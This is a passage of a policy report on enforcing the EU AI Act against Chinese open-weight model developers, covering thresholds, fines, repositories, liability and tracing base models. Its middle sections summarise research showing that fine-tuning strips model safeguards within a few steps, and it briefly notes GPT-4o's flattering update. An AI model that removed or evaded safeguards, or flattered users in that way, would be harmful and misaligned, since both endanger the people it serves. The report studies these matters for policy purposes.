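The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is nevertheless not dangerous enough. DeepSeek V4 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which side of the line a model is on. In its technical documentation, DeepSeek (2026) gives the larger version 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Using the approximation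 for training compute from the previous section:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³ tokens

The model would therefore cross the threshold if its main training run used more than about 34 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3, and the V4 document contains no token count.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, among other criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Downloads do not count toward that number, as with South Korea's user threshold, so the Commission would have to rely on the other criteria for open-weight models.

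### What the open-source exemption removes

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The developer must still produce the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the developer must not monetise the model, though the Commission accepts optional paid services alongside a free download. A licence can require users to credit the developer and can include narrow safety restrictions. It does not qualify if it permits only research, limits the number of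 users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

DeepSeek V4's MIT licence passes this test, as do the licences of most large Chinese models. Moonshot's licence for K3 probably fails, because larger companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement. If so, Moonshot must provide the full documentation and appoint a representative even if K3 poses no systemic risk. K3 may well be over the compute threshold, in which case these duties apply regardless of its licence.

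The open-source exemption does not require developers to publish their training data, although critics call it "open-washing" when a company describes a model as open source but hides its data. The Act requires a data summary separately, so a developer can break that requirement and still qualify as open source.

### When modifying a model makes a firm its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The firm then has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

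Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's compute, the level at which a modifier becomes a provider. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than most European companies could afford. Cursor's Composer 2 is an exception. Its Chinese base model accounted for about a quarter of its total compute, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it must provide the AI Office with documentation for its part of the work.

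If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk one. For an ordinary base model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the limit would fall from 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to 3.3 × 10²², about 33 times lower. A European firm that builds on a Chinese model can therefore take on legal duties because the developer did not disclose how much compute it used.

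The one-third rule is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a firm that removes them and republishes the weights would normally not become the provider under the rule.

### The Commission's powers and its first letters

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model's provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, using its own staff or outside experts. It can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

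Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for breaching its duties, ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A start-up with turnover below 500 million euros therefore risks a fine of up to 15 million euros. For Alibaba, whose annual revenue exceeds 100 billion dollars, the maximum would be more than 3 billion dollars.

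The European Commission calls its technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. European firms that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider. Such complaints could alert officials to a Chinese developer that supplies no documentation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while a legal analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model developers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

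One set of letters asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined the informal dialogues, and asked them to supply a summary and explain how they comply with copyright law. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright letters, but this is probably the total for all the letters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said about 10 companies received letters on safety and about 20 on copyright and data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also gives "more than 30" as the overall total.

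Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She did not name the Chinese companies, and it is not publicly known whether they replied.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could matter if the recipients did not reply. Mondaq explains that where the AI Office supervises AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and can be fined only for a false answer. Article 101 has no such exception for providers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office could probably fine them for not replying. A cautious official might still send a second, more formal demand first.

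### Who has signed up, and who checks

Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove their compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

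Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must explain their own method of compliance and can expect more questions. DeepSeek seems to have used the Code without signing it. Its V4 document calls the model a "general-purpose AI model" and has headings, such as "Technical means for model integration", that match the Code's documentation form, so DeepSeek probably wrote the document with the EU in mind.

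The AI Office has few people to read all this material. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with these, a team this size could closely examine only a few models at a time.

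### What Chinese developers have disclosed

The most quoted figures on Chinese compliance come from Cerqueira Da Costa's article of April 2026. He writes that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences, that only 12% disclose basic information about their training data, and that 88% are accessible in the EU. He names no study, sample or method of counting, so readers cannot check the figures or know what he counts as "basic" disclosure. The 97% is plausible, since the Manhattan Institute found that 81% of larger models were under one of just two permissive licences.

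His argument is weaker when he treats the 12% as evidence of violations. The Act's definition of open source does not include training data, so the figure does not show a gap with that definition, as he claims. Providers that publish no summary of their training data could be breaching a separate duty, but many of the models he counts may be too small to be general-purpose, or old enough that their providers have until 2027 to comply.

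A better source is the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that searches for published summaries and grades them. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, the lab reported 39 summaries. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summaries it had found. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including eight from four Chinese companies: ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent.

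The August letters may well have contributed to this increase. Some of it may also come from better searching, because the lab found that developers put summaries in obscure places. DeepSeek's V4 document, which includes a short description of its training data, dates from April. The lab lists no summary from Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, but none of the 46 models it lists as missing summaries is Chinese, which suggests that it has not finished checking Chinese developers.

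The Chinese summaries are about as good as the American ones. The lab gave Tencent and MiniMax a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, slightly better than OpenAI's C+ and D+. ByteDance's main language model got the same grades as Anthropic's leading models, C and D+. DeepSeek did worse, with D+ on both. V4's documentation lists public internet sources and licensed datasets as the origin of its data, with little other detail. Small European projects such as France's Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus got the highest grades.

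The much larger group of people who upload models rarely mentions the Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million descriptive pages on Hugging Face, along with a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. They found just over 1,500 genuine English-language mentions of the Act. On the descriptive pages, uploaders who mention the Act mostly claim compliance or assign responsibility to users, without explaining how anyone complies. The scarcity of mentions is weak evidence of law-breaking, because most uploaded models are too small for the Act's model rules and developers can publish their documents elsewhere. But the findings suggest that the AI Office cannot rely on Hugging Face pages to find out who is complying.

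### A laboratory that ignores the letters

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and posts the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The laboratory has annual revenue of 200 million euros and no office or representative in the EU. It does not notify the Commission or answer letters.

The AI Office does not need the laboratory's help to establish that the Act applies, because posting the weights placed the model on the EU market. If the laboratory has published its parameter and token counts, officials can estimate the training compute. Otherwise, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic-risk model on the basis of its benchmark results and other public evidence. Designation removes the open-source exemption, so the laboratory must meet every obligation in the last column of the table above. The Commission also has to publish a list of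 systemic-risk models, and a bank in Frankfurt may hesitate to use a listed model whose developer refuses to talk to the regulator.

Next, the Office requests the records under Article 91. Because the laboratory has no representative in the EU, the Office has to write to it in Hangzhou. The laboratory could face a fine for ignoring the request, but officials cannot go and collect the records, and the laboratory may need the Chinese government's permission to send them.

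The missing answers give the Commission grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. Because the weights are published, officials can download the model and test it as often as they like, if they have the hardware. To test a closed model, they would need the developer to give them API access. They still won't have the training data, the laboratory's own test results or its incident records.

If the tests reveal a serious danger, the Commission can order the laboratory to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Even a laboratory that complied could only delete its own page and publish a safer version. Article 93 also applies only to the provider, so the Commission would need other laws to act against a cloud company that hosts the model or a website that offers a copy.

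The last step is a fine, but the Commission must first send the laboratory its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The fine can be up to 15 million euros, because that limit is higher than 3% of the laboratory's revenue, which is 6 million. Courts in EU countries can enforce the fine against anything the laboratory owns there, but it owns nothing in the EU, and China's courts are very unlikely to help collect it.

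The Commission could still try to collect an unpaid fine later. If the laboratory opened a subsidiary in Dublin or signed a contract with a German carmaker, the Commission could try to seize its assets or the payments due to it. For a laboratory that hopes to sell in Europe one day, that risk far outweighs the paperwork it would avoid by not complying, but a laboratory that never intends to sell there can ignore the fine.

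### How credible is the threat?

Cerqueira Da Costa argues that this last situation is typical of Chinese developers. He writes that they have no European assets to seize, earn nothing from free downloads and cannot control copies. He names DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as entirely beyond the EU's reach and compares them to Clearview AI, which has refused to pay about 100 million euros in fines from five European regulators.

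He is right about the weights but overstates the developers' independence. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba sell access to hosted models as well as giving weights away, and Alibaba has cloud and retail businesses in Europe. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has even more to lose there. Clearview, by contrast, had no significant European customers by the time it refused to pay.

DeepSeek's record also suggests that late compliance is more likely than permanent refusal. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) reports that by late May 2025, a few months after rebuffing Italy's regulator, the company had appointed the EU representative that European data-protection law requires. DeepSeek has since produced documentation for V4 that looks designed for the AI Act, although the model's licence would exempt the company from much of that work if V4 is below the systemic-risk threshold.

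The Commission has yet to show that it can make a Chinese developer do anything harder than writing a document, such as delaying a release or paying for an independent evaluation. It has announced no fines under the model rules so far. Fining American developers could bring retaliation, since President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies, but fining only Chinese developers would look like discrimination.

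Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how it works for years. She wants the AI Office to concentrate its staff on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems sensible given the Office's size, but most of those developers are American companies that have already signed the Code and answer the Office's letters. The Office would learn more about how far its powers reach by including Moonshot, whose K3 is highly capable and probably outside the open-source exemption. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access to Europeans, so it could lose revenue there.

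## What can still be controlled once the weights are public?

Even if the Hangzhou laboratory that ignored the Commission's letters later deleted its model page, the model would still run on other people's machines. A regulator that wants to limit such a model has to work through businesses it has authority over that store, run or use copies of it.

### What publication takes away

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not replace or delete existing copies.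 Each firm using the model would have to choose to install the correction. Many products share a few base models, so one flaw can persist in many of them.

The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, examines which measures in an earlier framework for advanced models still work after publication. For models of moderate risk, that earlier framework relied on checking customers' identity, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where customers deploy the model. All three require users to reach the model through the developer, so publication removes them.

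How much these losses matter depends on what else is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an approach based on "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model is already public, another one changes little. But Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each looks acceptable by itself.

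### How long safeguards last

Safeguards built into the weights come with every copy of a model, unlike separate filters, but further training can weaken them, sometimes by accident. If a company trains a model on its own harmless documents, the model may then refuse fewer harmful requests.

Deliberate attempts to remove a model's safeguards usually succeed. According to Casper and colleagues, further training has repeatedly undone ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, each of which adjusts the weights on a small batch of examples. Researchers who design more resistant safeguards often report that these withstand training on thousands of examples or more, but when other teams tested such safeguards, the best held for only several hundred steps.

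*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Every model, including five with purpose-built defences, failed against at least one kind while keeping most of its general ability. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the result is weaker evidence about a model as large as K3. The test also measured whether a model would answer harmful requests, and a model that answers them may still lack dangerous knowledge.

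The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training, and their models withstood more retraining than earlier studies had tested. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a relevant textbook or paper, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear whether developers can filter out offensive hacking skills without losing defensive ones. Finally, developers have to filter before training, when a foreign regulator may not know that the model is planned.

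Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by how capable a well-equipped group could make it with further training. They would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model. Developers rarely test what such training could achieve. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

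People who want a model without safeguards seldom have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled team can do it and publish the result. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Criminals use open-weight models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

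### Model repositories

After the weights are published, a regulator can still impose duties on repositories, hosts, product makers, deployers in regulated sectors and owners of large computing clusters. There is no reliable breakdown of how much use passes through each, so any estimates of their shares are rough.

A repository such as Hugging Face could be required to remove a model when an authority orders it, refuse uploads that lack basic safety information, or check who downloads the most capable models. Current documentation is patchy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a descriptive page and 75% included some safety information, but only 21% referred to a policy on acceptable use. About 61% had permissive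 licences, which give little legal basis for forbidding particular uses. Chae and colleagues want each page to state which earlier models the model was built from, how its developer trained it to be safe, and how it performed in safety tests.

Duties on repositories would cover a large share of new downloads, because so many people use one site, but they would not affect copies that people already have. Uploaders can evade them by renaming a file or moving to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Enforcement is also slow. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found in November that many similar ones remained. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may give regulators more leverage, since Nvidia has far more to lose in foreign markets.

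These rules would also burden lawful users. Some security researchers need models that don't refuse questions about attacks. A student who uploads a small experimental model would have to fill in the same forms as Alibaba unless the rules exempted small models.

### Cloud and API hosts

A cloud company that runs K3 for its customers can do most of what Moonshot does on its own service. It can identify customers, keep records, put filters around the model, install a corrected version and end a customer's access, and a regulator could require any of these measures.

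Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run, and found that major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them. The rating is weak evidence of how well a control would withstand an opponent, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a host with the resources of a state. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed on five.

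Hosts probably handle most use of the largest open-weight models, because few customers own the hardware to run them. They handle a much smaller share of the use of models that fit on a laptop. Customers can also avoid domestic rules by going to a foreign host or a reseller. In China, resellers on Taobao and Telegram offer access to Anthropic's Claude models for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, described in TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

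The main harm to lawful users is to their privacy, since monitoring individual requests reveals far more than recording who rents a data centre. Filters can also block defenders, as they did during the intrusion at Hugging Face, where staff turned to a GLM model. In an interview reported by the Beijing news site Qianlong in *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model was a derivative distributed by Nvidia and argued that cutting off access to Chinese models would weaken defenders. If every host had to apply strict filters, only organisations with their own servers could do what Hugging Face did.

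### Product makers and regulated deployers

A regulator can still set rules for firms that sell AI products in its country, which often have an office and insurance there. It can require them to record which model they use, test the finished product, install safety updates and report accidents. These duties would protect people who use a model without knowing it, such as customers of a bank's chatbot, but would not cover anyone who runs a model privately. A firm can evade them by selling from abroad or by hiding which model it uses, which outsiders may struggle to prove. Small firms would face the highest costs relative to their size, because they would have to test a model without knowing much about how it was trained.

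Hospitals, banks, power companies and ministries already answer to supervisors who can inspect them. A supervisor could require each institution to keep an inventory of its models, get approval before replacing any of them, and have a plan for working without them. A government could use the inventories to see how many of its hospitals depend on one developer.

These institutions account for a small share of all use, but a faulty answer there can injure someone or cut off electricity. Staff who ignore the rules are the weak point. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Deployers that comply would spend more time on paperwork and adopt new models more slowly, which would probably burden a rural clinic more than a teaching hospital.

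### Owners of large computing clusters

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Regulators could require the owners of these chips to identify large customers, record big jobs and refuse customers who won't say who they are. These rules would cover most large-scale retraining and some hosting of very large models. But few regulators have jurisdiction over many such owners. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI-cluster performance and China about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Gomes. American rules on rented computing power therefore affect users in many other countries.

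Customers can avoid reporting by splitting a job between providers or renting computing power abroad. The reporting duty would also miss most removal of safeguards, because the jobs are small. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. For lawful customers, the main drawback is the risk to confidentiality, since a record of large jobs can reveal a company's research plans.

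### When a repository removes a model

Suppose that in December 2026, more than four months after K3's weights appeared, an authority persuades Hugging Face to remove Moonshot AI's page for the model. The same page is also in a catalogue for Dell's customers, and another copy seems to belong to an ordinary user. Hosting companies had K3 running within days of its release, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*.

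| Use of K3 | After Hugging Face removes Moonshot's page |
|---|---|
| New downloads from that page | Stop |
| Software that fetches the file from that page each time it starts | Stops until its owner points it to another copy |
| Downloads from other pages and sites | Continue until each copy is removed |
| Cloud companies that host K3 | Continue from their own copies |
| Moonshot's own app and API | Continue |
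| A university that has already downloaded K3 | Continues |
| Derivative models | Continue |

The authority would achieve more if it also ordered domestic hosts to stop offering K3, because the model is so large that few users could run it themselves. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but the hardware has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, at 288 gigabytes each, has 2.3 terabytes of memory, which is enough for the 1.56-terabyte file and some working space. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for serving many users.

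After both orders, most individuals and small firms could use K3 only through Moonshot or a host abroad. Ministries, large companies and well-funded criminals could keep running their own copies. Enthusiasts could link sixteen desktop machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each, which would hold the model but run it much more slowly.

The same two orders would change very little for a model with 8 billion parameters, because anyone with a copy can run it on a good laptop. Size also gives less protection over time, as developers distil the abilities of large models into smaller ones.

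### Liability when the developer is out of reach

If an injured person can't realistically sue a developer in Beijing, the law can let her sue someone closer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, does this for software. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. Under the directive's preamble, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

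Suppose a firm in Lyon builds a health app on a Chinese model, and the app recommends a dangerous dose of medicine to a user. The firm is liable for the harm even if the fault lay in the model. The user may also have a claim against the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Because the developer is outside the EU, the model's importer and the developer's authorised representative are liable too.

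A downloaded model may have no importer, because the importer is whoever first places a foreign product on the EU market, and a developer that uploads its own weights has probably done that itself. A representative may be easier to find, since the AI Act requires many foreign developers to appoint one. If the representative's written mandate also meets the directive's definition, the representative could face claims from injured people as well as questions from the AI Office.

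It is also unclear whether a file of weights is itself a product. The directive covers software but excludes information such as "the mere source code of software", and it does not mention weights. The Lyon firm is liable either way, because its app is clearly software.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a derivative model for free is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the model into a product is liable for its defects. DeepSeek and Moonshot probably cannot use this exemption because their free weights help promote paid services, though no court has ruled on this. Hugging Face has little risk of liability when it only offers free downloads, because the directive's rule for online platforms applies to sites where consumers make contracts with traders.

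A firm that substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially is treated as its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules define a substantial modification, a court asks whether the change was unforeseen, altered the product's performance or purpose, and created or increased a hazard. Removing a model's safeguards could meet this test, even though it uses far too little computing power for the firm to count as the model's provider under the AI Act.

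The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has. It will also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The Lyon firm can try to recover its costs from the Chinese developer, but open-source licences usually disclaim liability and a judgment would be hard to enforce in China. Insurers may therefore ask which model a product uses, and a developer that publishes nothing about its testing could lose European customers.

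Liability under the directive is limited to death, injury, and damage to private property and data, and only people can claim, not companies. It does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. It is also of little use against a criminal who runs a private copy.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so they cover a new app built on K3 but not K3 itself, which was released earlier. Each member state must pass its own law by that date, and only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the older national law.

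### The open-weight paradox

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued in April 2026 that restricting open-weight models can make AI harder to supervise, which he calls the open-weight paradox. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so their institutions can either download one or send their data to a foreign company. If governments restrict downloads without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules. Officials would then see less of how people use AI, and the danger might not fall much.

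His evidence that people move elsewhere is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and the Gartner survey on prohibited tools, but neither concerns restrictions on published weights. The resale of Claude in China is more relevant, because people who lack official access buy it from intermediaries that may keep their data. But none of this evidence shows how many people would give up instead. With K3, many probably would, because they could not run it themselves.

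The argument also assumes that officials can now see how people use models. They can see some hosted use, but they already cannot see what people do with a model on a private machine. The argument is therefore stronger against banning hosts from offering a model than against limiting which weights developers publish.

Gomes adds that retraining can also remove safeguards from closed models, since some developers let customers retrain them through an API. Researchers have removed safeguards this way. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data, block the customer and withdraw the altered model.

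His alternative is to build controls into chips, which would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and report regularly to an authority. He acknowledges that older chips would stay in use for years and that the plan depends on a few manufacturers. A larger problem is that tying these models to approved machines would restrict access, since people could no longer run them wherever they liked.

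Others propose layers of control that begin before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would let developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Independent evaluators would set safety thresholds, and governments would prepare for misuse. Tse and colleagues would have developers publish the safest models freely, withhold the most dangerous, and release those in between first to vetted users or through an API. Once a model is public, repositories, hosts and deployers would provide the remaining layers.

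This partly answers Gomes, because most users would keep legal access to useful models and have less reason to look elsewhere. Its weakness is that the early layers depend on every leading developer. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Some Chinese developers have become more cautious about releasing weights. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights in August 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. They link these decisions to signals from the Chinese government, including a proposed export ban. A foreign regulator can't order a developer to take such precautions, but it could bar domestic hosts and hospitals from using a new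 model unless outside evaluators had time to test it before release.

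## How can a regulator find out which model is inside a product?

A rule that keeps untested models out of hospitals works only if each hospital knows which models its software contains. Hospitals often can't tell, because software firms rent or retrain someone else's model and sell the result under their own name. Mint reports that an order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from US federal civilian agencies' systems. An agency that finds no mention of DeepSeek in its contracts could still be running a model derived from it.

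Recalls are also difficult when a regulator doesn't know which products contain a model. If testers found that a popular model gave dangerous advice about drug doses, a regulator could warn the firms known to use it, but the warning would not reach the customers of a firm that had renamed it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Inspectors can find a radio on a tower more easily than a model that a firm has downloaded, adapted and built into other products.

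### Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026. It said it had made the model by further training "a base model", which it did not name. Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers at the time, according to a later letter to the company from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026).

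A developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what an application sends and receives, and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", which stood for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning. Anysphere then confirmed it, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the American host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

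Anysphere could have defeated Fynn's method by renaming the model. Without a revealing name, outsiders have had to rely on weaker clues. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* reports that users suspected Cursor's first Composer model had a Chinese base because its reasoning switched into Chinese and it seemed to split text into tokens as DeepSeek's models do. Another developer reportedly prompted SWE-1.5, a coding model from the American firm Cognition, and got the answer that it was built on Z.ai's GLM. A model's answer about its own identity is poor evidence, because training data often contains other models' answers. The way a model splits text is a better clue, but developers can reuse a published tokeniser (the component that does the splitting) without using the model it came from.

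Rakuten AI 3.0 was easier to trace because Rakuten published its files. The company launched it in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, the government's AI programme. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. These files contain the settings that software uses to assemble the network, such as its architecture and number of layers. Another Geniac-funded model, from the Japanese lab Abeja, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

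A developer can copy another model's architecture and train new weights for it, so a configuration file alone can't show which model is inside a product. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2, whose configuration file names DeepSeek's architecture. Anyone with enough storage can also compare the weights of Rakuten's model with DeepSeek's, and a funding programme could do so before it pays.

### What three American companies told Congress

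The two House committees began investigating companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. They added the food-delivery company DoorDash on 31 July (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Their report came out on 20 November.

The letter to Anysphere shows how much a regulator might have to ask for. It requested records of the alternatives to K2.5 Anysphere had considered, every route users' code travelled, any tests for hidden backdoors, and internal discussions about whether to tell customers where the model came from. The committees also reviewed companies' written answers and internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Most of the evidence about the three companies came from the companies themselves.

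Airbnb uses Qwen in customer support. In a statement to Reuters, reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the company said that its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models. It said it uses a limited number of Chinese models, only through approved providers based in the United States, and keeps the data separate. These measures address the risk that conversations reach China, but not any fault in the models' weights.

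DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Its precautions are more relevant to the second problem. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats, checks model files and uses overlapping guardrails. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

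The committees concluded that American companies already use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. They chose three companies whose use was already public, so their findings can't show how common the practice is. The two Republican chairmen who led the investigation also want to ban Chinese models from government systems. But tracking is hard whatever their politics, since the committees took seven months to produce an account of three companies that cooperated.

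### Declarations and bills of materials

The easiest way to find out which model a product contains is to require the seller to declare it. Hugging Face's model pages have one field for the base model and another for how the new model relates to it, such as a fine-tuned version or a merge. Both fields depend on the uploader's honesty. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form when they used another model's outputs to develop their own, which leaves later users with a "hidden heritage problem". The most downloaded of the 500 models they studied were no better documented than the rest.

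An AI bill of materials extends this from a model to a whole product by listing the models, datasets and other components inside it in a format that software can read. Software suppliers already produce such lists for ordinary code, so that customers can check whether they use a shared component when someone finds a flaw in it. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. A useful entry would give the exact version of the base model, each later modification and who made it, and who hosts the result.

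Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House committees' 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for where models are sourced from. Neither can reveal a false declaration. Sellers also copy entries from their own suppliers, so one false or missing entry carries through to every later product, and a host can replace a model overnight without any new purchase that would prompt an update. But a regulator can enforce a signed declaration. If Anysphere had been required to tell its customers which model Composer 2 was based on, Fynn's discovery would have been evidence of an offence rather than only an embarrassment.

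No one seems to have reliably measured how often such declarations are wrong. A regulator could do so by applying the technical checks below to a random sample of products.

### Comparing files and weights

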